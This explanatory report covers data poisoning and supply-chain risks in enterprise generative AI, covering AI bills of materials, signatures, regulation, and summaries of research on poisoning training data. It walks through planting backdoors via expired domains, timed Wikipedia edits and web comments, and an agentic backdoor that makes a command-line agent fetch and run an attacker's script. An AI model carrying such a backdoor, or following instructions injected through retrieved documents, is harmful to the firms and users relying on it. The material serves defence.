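# Data poisoning and supply-chain compromise in enterprise generative AI

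## How outside data, models and software enter a company's AI system

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from patterns it has learned from examples. Few companies that use it build it from scratch. A typical company takes a pretrained model from a supplier, adjusts it with some of its own data, connects it to its documents and runs the result on free software written by outside developers. Security specialists call these parts, and the people and sites that make and deliver them, the system's supply chain. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, groups the parts into data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services.

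An attacker who cannot break into a company may still be able to reach the outside data, models or software it uses. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a code compromise, the attacker swaps a file or library for one that runs hostile code.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects, enough to fill every role from data collection to serving answers. Those projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those packages need in turn (transitive dependencies), the count rises to 11,508, with roughly 392 million lines of code in all. The packages, which nobody at the company picked, contain nearly four times as many lines as the 48 projects themselves. Few companies would run all 48 projects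 at once, so the total indicates scale and is not a forecast for any one firm.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer has an AI assistant that reads claims, looks up the policy and drafts replies for its claims handlers. The assistant's base model is open-weight, which means the supplier publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The insurer downloaded them from a model hub, a site that hosts models and datasets. Its engineers then used 24,500 examples from its claims work to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour without altering the base weights. A retrieval store holds policy wordings, internal guidance and documents that claimants and repairers send in.

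A small open-source library, easy to overlook, routes some of the assistant's requests to the base model and others to different models. The insurer's engineers change their software often, and an automatic process assembles a new version, called a build, 40 times a day. Each build downloads the routing library again from a package registry, the public site from which programmers install such libraries. The insurer therefore accepts whatever copy is on the registry at the time of each build, which is every 36 minutes if the builds are evenly spaced.

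### From web text to a released model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the supplier gathers text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) until its weights capture general patterns of language. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get words into a collection of that size. Some dataset publishers also distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

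The insurer sees none of this text unless the supplier discloses it. Even the supplier has a limited view of it, because nobody can audit all of a corpus this large by hand (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*).

A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the supplier puts it through post-training. In the common method that NIST describes, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them. Other people then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score outputs, and the main model is trained to produce answers that score highly. These datasets are far smaller than the web corpus, and the supplier controls them more closely. But suppliers sometimes recruit large numbers of people to write and rank answers, and each of them can put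 data into the training set.

Outsiders cannot check a supplier's training run by repeating it. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because the order of operations on the chips varies and small rounding differences compound over millions of steps. The supplier's own log of the training run is therefore the only authoritative account of how the weights were produced.

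### From the hub to the running service

Whoever controls a publisher's account on a model hub can change what customers download. This is normally the publisher, but sometimes an attacker who has stolen the publisher's password. Third parties also upload versions of popular models that they have compressed, merged with other models or trained further. Besides the weights, a model's repository usually contains a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It often also contains a template that arranges the user's words into the model's input, and sometimes program code that runs when the model loads.

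The insurer can open all of these files, but reading them does not always show what they will do. Cesarano and Monperrus separate parts whose logic someone has written down, such as scripts, templates and configuration files, from trained parts, such as model weights. An engineer can read a script and work out what it will do, but the weights are a very long list of numbers, and inspecting them does not reveal how the model will behave.

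The insurer can see most clearly what enters its system during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It holds all 24,500 examples and could read them, though at one minute each that would take more than 400 hours. The people who can influence this dataset include the staff who selected the examples and, indirectly, every claimant whose letter appears in one. Many companies also collect the running system's logs and user ratings and train on them later, so a person who only uses the assistant may contribute to its next version. The finished adapter also depends on the exact base weights the engineers trained it with. Its effect on a different version of the base model is undefined, and no standard packaging tool enforces a match between the adapter and its base model.

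Unlike training, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Software splits each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a searchable index. When a handler asks a question, the system fetches the closest passages and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can get a document into the store can therefore get text into the model's input, and a repairer's invoice might contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. The insurer can read these documents and delete a bad one, which is much easier than removing something a model has learned. Deleting the document ends its influence on later answers unless an earlier output has copied the text elsewhere.

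The insurer also relies on software libraries. Their maintainers can change the code, as can anyone who obtains the maintainers' credentials or takes over the systems that publish their releases. The insurer's build process packs the libraries, the application and much of an operating system into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any server. Engineers usually start from an image somebody else prepared. An image's contents come from several layers, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single manifest lists them all. The insurer could read most of this code but in practice will read almost none of it.

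The last stage is inside the insurer, where outsiders have less access but mistakes and intrusions can still cause harm. Configuration files determine which model version answers which request, so an operator can redirect traffic to a different model without changing any model file. The build system holds passwords for registries and production servers, which makes it a valuable target.

### A firm that only calls an API

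A second invented firm, a broker, sends its text to a closed model on a supplier's servers and receives text back over an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The broker never holds the model's weights, so it doesn't risk opening a model file that runs malicious code, but it also can't examine them.

| Part | The insurer | The broker |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training data | Sees what the supplier discloses | Sees what the supplier discloses |
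| Base weights | Holds the files, and can scan them, test them and keep an old version | Can test answers but never sees the files |
| Fine-tuning data | Can read every example | Usually has none |
| Retrieval documents | Decides what goes in | Decides what goes in, if it uses retrieval |
| Libraries | Needs software to run the model as well as the application | Needs the application and a small library for calling the API |
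| Model updates | Chooses when to change version | May get a new version without notice |

The last row matters even when no attacker is involved. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. This is one narrow task on one model, but it illustrates the risk to the broker, whose prompts and tests may suddenly run on a different version from the one they were tuned to. If the supplier has stopped serving the old version, the broker cannot go back. The broker also leaves the supplier to check the weights and model files, and must rely on what the supplier reports.

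### Poisoned weights and hostile code

An attacker could slip examples into the insurer's fine-tuning data in which the letter contains an odd reference code and the claim is approved whatever its merits. The rest of the dataset shows ordinary decisions. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples, so the model may learn to judge ordinary letters normally but approve any letter that carries the code. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the code that activates it is the trigger. The approval is the payload, the harmful action the attack delivers. A trigger can also be subtler than a code, such as a phrasing, a topic or a language.

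Poisoning can also happen before a company obtains a model. In one published experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Attackers can instead tamper with a model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning, and then offer it for download. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. NIST cites research in which they survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Some attacks use no trigger and instead bias a model on one subject or make it worse overall.

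The file contains no hostile program in any of these cases. Poisoned weights are the same kind and quantity of numbers as clean ones. They do harm only when someone acts on the model's answers or the system does so automatically. The model may also do well on standard benchmarks, because they do not include the trigger.

Malicious code can do harm without any output from the model. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, and attackers have uploaded malicious files of this kind to public hubs. A software library can also run code when it is installed or first used. Attackers exploited this in early 2026, when they published a malicious release of the routing library LiteLLM. The code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so on the insurer's build server it could copy passwords before the assistant drafts any letters.

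The two threats therefore need different checks, and each check is nearly useless against the other threat. To guard against hostile code, the insurer can scan files for executable instructions, insist on formats that store only weights, and open unknown files on an isolated machine. None of these measures detects or removes a backdoor. To guard against a backdoor, the insurer has to examine the training data where it can, test the model's behaviour and restrict what the model's output can trigger. The search for hostile code has to come first, because testing behaviour means loading the model, and any hostile code in the file will run before the first test question. NIST likewise finds conventional scanning of model files useful for some supply-chain risks but thinks poisoned models require new methods. It also advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component.

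The two attacks can be hard to tell apart. NCSC New Zealand warns of malware hidden in pieces inside a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not look, and reassembled when the model loads or runs. In this case the weights merely store ordinary code, and the model could still pass a behavioural test. A hostile input template is also hard to classify, because it can change how the model behaves without altering any weights, yet anyone who opens it can read it.

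Published lists classify these attacks differently, which can confuse a company comparing them. NIST treats data poisoning and model poisoning as kinds of supply-chain attack. OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, released a list of top risks for language-model applications in August that has separate entries for supply chain and for data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A supplier that ticks "supply chain" on a questionnaire may have checked only its code.

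### What "verified" can mean

People use "verified" to mean that a model file is unchanged, that the named publisher made it, or that it is safe to use. If a record at the insurer reads "base model: verified", a reader can't tell which of these someone checked.

To check that a file is unchanged, the insurer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the hash the publisher lists. A match rules out damage or substitution in transit, but it doesn't establish who made the file, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the listed hash. The insurer needs a digital signature to establish that, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved the file. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate models and datasets, describes the benefit as assurance against tampering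 in transit.

Hashes and signatures do not show that a model is safe. NCSC New Zealand cautions that they only verify a file's integrity against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. If an attacker breaks into the supplier's training cluster and plants a backdoor, the supplier may unknowingly hash and sign the poisoned weights. When an insurer downloads the file, both checks succeed because it matches what the supplier published.

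A valid signature may also cover less than the buyer assumes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and metadata open to later changes. The company may also run a different file from the one the supplier signed. Many users prefer a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. A third party usually makes this copy and can sign it, but the signature does not show that the copy is a faithful conversion of the supplier's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one popular format for such copies and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file and compare. These missing records are not evidence that anyone tampered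 with the copies.

Model signing is spreading. NVIDIA, the chip maker, signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking those signatures at download is still a manual step. Participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 found it hard to decide whether to trust a model and said their teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026).

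## Listing the components and asking suppliers for evidence

When attackers published the malicious LiteLLM release in early 2026, every company that built with the library had to find out whether any of its systems had installed that release. A company can check this quickly by searching a current list of its components. Without one, it has to go through its servers and container images while attackers may already be using stolen passwords. Security teams call such a list an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. It extends the software bill of materials that many companies already produce for their ordinary programs.

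### What to record

A model's name does not identify it, because the publisher can put new files under the old name. The insurer should record the exact revision (the identifier a hub gives to one state of a repository), a hash of each file, the publishing account and any parent model. The tokenizer and the input template, usually called the chat template, need entries and hashes of their own. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* argues that a company's integrity rules must name templates explicitly.

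Some entries record a link between two components. The adapter's entry, for example, names the revision of its base model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out two similar links that no packaging tool tracks. A retrieval index depends on the model that turned the documents into numbers, and a prompt may depend on the format of the model's answers.

The listing for a quantized copy also needs details of the conversion. Among the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, 148 made the source material obtainable, but only 19 model cards gave the version of the conversion software. The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any file in a popular 4-bit format from the model card's information alone. Once they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the treatment of individual layers, they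 reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard PC processors. Publishers could record both details with little effort.

The insurer can list a dataset of 24,500 claims letters without copying the letters into the list. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording references to the data, descriptions of how people or programs transformed it, and hashes that tie it to the model. The insurer might record which archive the letters came from, who selected them, what was removed and the hash of the final file. For a library, it needs to record the exact version, the registry, a hash and the name of the package that brought the library in. A lock file, in which a build tool fixes exact versions, supplies most of this.

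An extract from the insurer's list could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Part | Version | Hash | Origin | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Revision 4b7e91 | a91c… | Supplier's hub account; training data undisclosed | No parent declared |
| Tokenizer | Revision 4b7e91 | 03df… | Same repository | Base weights |
| Chat template | Edited copy, 3 June | c27a… | Supplier's file with an engineer's changes | Base weights |
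| Claims adapter | Build 12 | 7e50… | The insurer | Base revision 4b7e91; claims dataset of 14 May |
| Claims dataset | 14 May, 24,500 examples | e8b4… | Claims archive, without customers' names | Claims adapter |
| Routing library | 2.3.1 | 5ac9… | Public package registry | Web-request library 0.9.4 |

The insurer calculated the hashes itself, but "No parent declared" is only the supplier's account. The list should show which entries the insurer established and which the supplier reported. Any of the 40 daily builds can make the last row out of date, so the build system has to write a new list every time and keep the old ones. Otherwise nobody can establish later which version was running at a given time.

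### Finding the parts behind the parts

Engineers usually know which packages they chose but seldom know which other packages those depend on. In the 48-project reference system, a list of direct dependencies would leave out more than half of the packages. A list generated from the finished container image is therefore better than one generated from the engineers' requirements file, though it will still omit any model that the program downloads when it starts.

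Tracing a model's ancestors takes more guesswork. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, has metadata fields for a model's parent and its training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) started with the metadata of 3,988 language models, then fetched the metadata of every parent and dataset named there, and continued until nothing new appeared. It found 708 datasets. This method stops wherever a publisher has left a field empty, so *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several metadata sources, beginning with the model's tags. The insurer has only a few models to trace, so one engineer could also read their model cards and any linked papers.

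Many open models cannot be traced to their datasets. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 152,246 Hugging Face models. They could link only 39,942, about a quarter, to a dataset named by the publisher of the model or of one of its ancestors. They could match 10,193 of the 12,514 distinct dataset names to a dataset on Hugging Face, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. Both model publishers and model users rank undocumented base models and scattered registries as the worst obstacles to tracing, according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026).

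When the insurer can't trace a component any further, it should write "unknown" rather than leave the field blank, because a later reader wouldn't know whether a blank meant "none" or that nobody had looked.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Two open formats can hold these entries. OWASP maintains CycloneDX, which reached version 1.7 in October 2025. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, whose version 3.0, released in 2024, includes a set of fields for AI, called a profile. A small revision, 3.0.1, followed that December.

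| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with a built-in model card | An AI package |
| Dataset | A component of type "data" | A dataset package, with its own profile |
| Parent model | An "ancestor" in the component's pedigree | A "descendantOf" relationship |
| Training data | A reference inside the model card | A "trainedOn" relationship |
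| Known gaps | A group of parts marked incomplete or unknown | A relationship marked incomplete, or with no assertion |
| Source of the information | Citations for individual fields | Creation details for each element |
| Usual file type | JSON or XML | JSON-LD |

For most companies, the choice of format depends on which one their existing scanners read. CycloneDX has one advantage for the insurer: its citations can show that the supplier provided one field and the insurer calculated another. Converting between the formats can lose detail because their fields do not correspond one to one. Both formats leave most of the AI fields optional, so a valid file can contain almost nothing about the model.

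### How much publishers disclose

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free OWASP tool on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and obtained 97,940 bills of materials. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Every file earned all 20 points for the fields that CycloneDX requires, but only 39.35% named a dataset and 9.76% contained a safety assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 files had one that went beyond placeholder text.

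These figures reflect the tool's limits as well as what publishers left out. Seven fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 files, although at least some publishers had very likely written about these subjects. Part of the reason may be that several of the seven fields have names from SPDX's AI profile, while the tool writes CycloneDX. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of generated bills in which 99.18% of the missing fields were either absent from the model card or in a section the tool did not read. The missing information may also be in a document that the card links to. A company can use such a tool for a first draft, but somebody then has to read the card and the documents it links to.

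A complete entry is still only a statement by the publisher. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that creators write model cards by hand and nobody guarantees their accuracy. It proposes a training platform, run by a neutral party, that records the datasets, base model, settings and output files during training and signs the record. This would be much better evidence than a model card, but it covers only the training step, so a dataset that was already poisoned would appear in the signed record with the correct hash.

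A model's licence label may not match the files that come with it. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let anyone reuse a work if they keep its licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of them. Among applications using models that did have the text and notice, only 5.75% had kept the notice. These omissions are a legal problem, not a sign of tampering, but information about a model's origin gets lost in the same way as the model passes from one project to the next.

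Signatures are a partial remedy. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, found that signing depended mainly on the registry's policy and much less on publicity about attacks. A missing signature on a model may therefore mean only that the hub did not require one.

### How flagged models spread

Developers use some models despite public warnings about them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations while a model runs, but not data poisoning. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, used Hugging Face's parent-model tags to find fine-tuned versions, and looked for the names in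 web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one GitHub repository. Their names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories also produce software packages (185 in total, mostly container images), which may spread the models further. Another 419 models had a flagged model listed as their parent, and users had downloaded these descendants 22,963 times.

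One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. Of its 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four had moved to a safer file format, and most had never been scanned. A company that looked only at a descendant's page could easily miss the warning on the parent, so the insurer should check each ancestor on its list.

A program can name a model without ever loading it, so the 5,040 projects were not necessarily in danger. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face publishes for software tests. But the search could not cover private code or names that a program assembles while running, and Nguyen and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound. Their closer look at five software frameworks provides stronger evidence. They found 553 places where the code would load a flagged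 model by a route that matched the model's reported flaw, without the relevant protection.

The researchers also examined how developers load these models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding test code. Their software converted each file into a graph of how the model's name moves through the program, then searched for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of a hash or of the model's origin, which is good evidence that such checks are rare in public code. Where the code tested a condition before loading, the purpose was to choose a model or to see whether a saved copy existed. However, the search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it would have missed a check made by a handful of careful projects. Some companies may also verify models in their build systems, outside the Python code.

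### What a list cannot show

A bill of materials records claims without testing them. Like a signature, it can be valid for a model with a backdoor. It can also name the wrong parent model if the publisher made a mistake or wanted to hide a suspicious parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the phrase "lineage mirages" for histories that sparse metadata has obscured.

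A list also contains only what its maker thought to include, so it may omit an API that an engineer connected last week or a model on somebody's laptop. The list is most useful after a warning arrives from elsewhere, because it can show within minutes which systems contain the affected part. To learn whether an unflagged part is safe, the insurer has to test it.

### Questions for the supplier of a closed model

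The broker's list is much shorter. For the model itself, the broker can enter only the supplier, the model's name, a version if the supplier gives one, and the small library that calls the API. The supplier has to provide everything else, preferably in the contract, where a false answer has consequences.

| Subject | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Version changes | Can the broker stay on a dated version? How much notice will it get before the supplier withdraws or alters that version? Can safety filters or hidden instructions change separately? |
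| Data provenance | What kinds of sources did the training data come from, and when? Which contractors wrote or ranked answers? Does the supplier keep hashes of what it collected, and how does it look for poisoned examples? |
| Customers' fine-tuning data | Does the supplier train shared models on it? Does each customer's adapter have separate storage and access rights? Who among the staff can read the data, and when does the supplier delete it? |
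| Incidents | Does "incident" include poisoned training data and compromised libraries, or only stolen customer data? How soon will the supplier notify customers, and will it name the affected versions and dates? |

The broker can partly check the supplier's answer about versions. It can log the version name returned with each response and send the same set of test questions every day to see whether the answers drift. The test questions catch broad changes better than rare ones. If an update altered one answer in a thousand, a set of 200 questions would have only an 18% chance of including an affected answer. Models also vary their wording from one run to the next, which makes small changes harder to see, so steady results do not prove that the weights are the same.

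A customer can partly test isolation too. If it has a fine-tuned model, it can open a second account and try to reach the model from there. It can also put a few made-up phrases into its fine-tuning data and later prompt the supplier's general model to complete them. If the general model produces one, the data has almost certainly leaked into shared training. If it doesn't, the customer has learned little, because a model may have trained on a phrase and still not repeat it. The customer has to rely on the supplier's word or an outside auditor's report for staff access and deletion.

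Answers about training data are the hardest to check. The broker can compare them with the supplier's published documents. A contradiction would be informative, but agreement may only mean that one person wrote both. Specific answers still deserve more weight than general ones such as "we use trusted data", because an auditor could examine a claim like "We hash every source at collection and keep the log for five years".

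The broker cannot test a supplier's promise to report incidents until one happens, but it can ask to see an earlier notice. It should also ask what the supplier would do after reporting an incident. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) gathered 312,868 security discussions among AI developers and studied a sample of 753 in detail. They found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. A supplier that discovers a poisoned model may therefore be able to offer only an earlier version, if it kept one.

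### What official bodies advise

None of the documents in this part is law, although a contract or a regulator can make them binding on a particular company.

In May 2025 CISA and the NSA, two US security agencies, published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to track where data came from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate approved changes. For a model trained by someone else, it says the developer should be able to describe its data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. It urges caution about models without such assurances. Even a certificate is limited evidence, because a supplier that never looked for poisoning could honestly say it knew of none. In 2026 NCSC New Zealand and its partners published guidance that also covers the rest of the supply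 chain.

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, describes attacks and possible defences but does not set requirements. For datasets published as lists of web addresses, it recommends checking that the downloaded content has not changed.

OWASP's 2025 list, which preceded the August 2026 edition, covers the supply chain in entry LLM03 and data and model poisoning in LLM04. In that list, OWASP recommends vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory of components and tracking the origin and transformation of data. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the entries to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. For example, it relates supply-chain risk to downloading code without an integrity check, and poisoning to poor verification of data's authenticity. A company that already tracks faults by this catalogue can add AI components to the same system.

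### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pretrained components. The article does not prescribe a bill of materials or any particular test. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

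The insurer's assistant may not be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but the assistant drafts replies about claims. If the insurer later used the same model to help set health premiums, it would have to reconsider whether the system is high-risk.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that companies put on the EU market. It generally does not cover an assistant that the insurer builds and uses only internally, or a model that a supplier offers purely as an online service. The insurer may still benefit, because the Act applies to makers of the commercial software that the insurer installs. From 11 December 2027, those makers must take care in choosing outside components, including open-source ones, and draw up a software bill of materials. The bill must cover at least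 the top-level dependencies, but the maker does not have to publish it, so a customer that wants a fuller list has to ask for one in the contract.

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. It must also inform affected users.

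## Choosing a base model: the risk of poisoned pretraining data

A company choosing a base model can compare prices, test scores and licences, but it can find out very little about the training data. To plant a backdoor through that data, an attacker has to get documents into the corpus, and the model has to learn the intended behaviour from them and keep it through the supplier's post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately and on small models, so a buyer has to judge how far the results apply to the much larger models on sale.

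### Buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits

Datasets published as lists of web addresses become easier to poison as they age, because some of the listed domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

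The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for images without serving any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images and training an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted image the label the researchers had chosen.

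Checking pictures against their original hashes stops this attack, and the maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after the researchers' warning. However, a strict check can discard much of a dataset. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many sites had probably just resized or re-encoded their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would.

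The same researchers found a way to poison text from Wikipedia. Developers get its articles by downloading a complete copy, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it will reach a given article. If the attacker edits the article just before then, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverses it on the live site minutes later.

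Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing history, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia could also copy the articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections made in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%.

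### Posting comments on other people's pages

Even a successful attack on Wikipedia reaches only a small part of a modern corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines a much wider route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. An attacker doesn't need control of these sites and can use a program to post on thousands of them.

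Most comments never reach a training corpus, so the researchers estimated the losses at each step. They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then extracted the plain text with a program that kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality filter, so about 5.5% passed all three steps.

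The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The great majority of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. A program that recognised comment systems could skip those pages and would need to post on only about 6,300.

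The 3.4% figure is the least certain. A page with a comment system may still require a login, hold new comments for review or block automated posts. For ethical reasons, the researchers posted only on test sites they had set up, so they did not measure how many real sites would accept the comments. They also used one set of filters, and a commercial supplier's may be stricter or looser. The estimate is good enough to show that comments are a practical route, but the true number of pages could be several times higher or lower.

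Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, since these too let outsiders put text on other people's pages. The advertisements failed because a browser fetches them after the page has loaded, and Common Crawl saves the page before then.

### How many documents a simple backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

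The researchers trained each model on 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random among the clean ones. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure success, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated how much less predictable the output became. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text.

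The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

In a second experiment, the researchers poisoned a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. When the researchers continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened. Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern, which matters for companies that fine-tune models on their own datasets.

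These experiments are good evidence that a large corpus does not dilute a simple backdoor. They are much weaker evidence about a product a company might buy, because the researchers did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn. Anthropic, the AI developer whose staff worked on the study, says in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also considers getting text into the corpus a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed.

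Graf's estimate does not apply directly to Souly's 250 poisoned documents, which were much longer than Graf's comments. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in all. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words. An attacker could write longer comments, but long runs of gibberish may not get through the filters. Some suppliers also use a program to rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived it. The figure of 190,000 pages therefore applies to inserting 250 short, readable comments, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

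### A backdoor that runs commands

A poisoned model that can run commands could do far more damage than one that only produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such a model run an attacker's command. They pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's request by typing commands into a computer. Only the pretraining data was poisoned. Post-training had three stages: training on sample answers, on preferences between pairs of answers, and on tasks whose results a program could check.

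The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same memorised command can deliver different attacks.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a row of rare Unicode characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training.

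For each test prompt they ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the finished agents gave these results:

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% measures how often the agent ran the command at least once in 32 runs, so the rate for a single run could be much lower. An agent with an 8% chance on each run would reach about 93% over 32 runs. This measure suits an attacker who has many victims and needs to succeed only once, but it overstates the danger of any single request.

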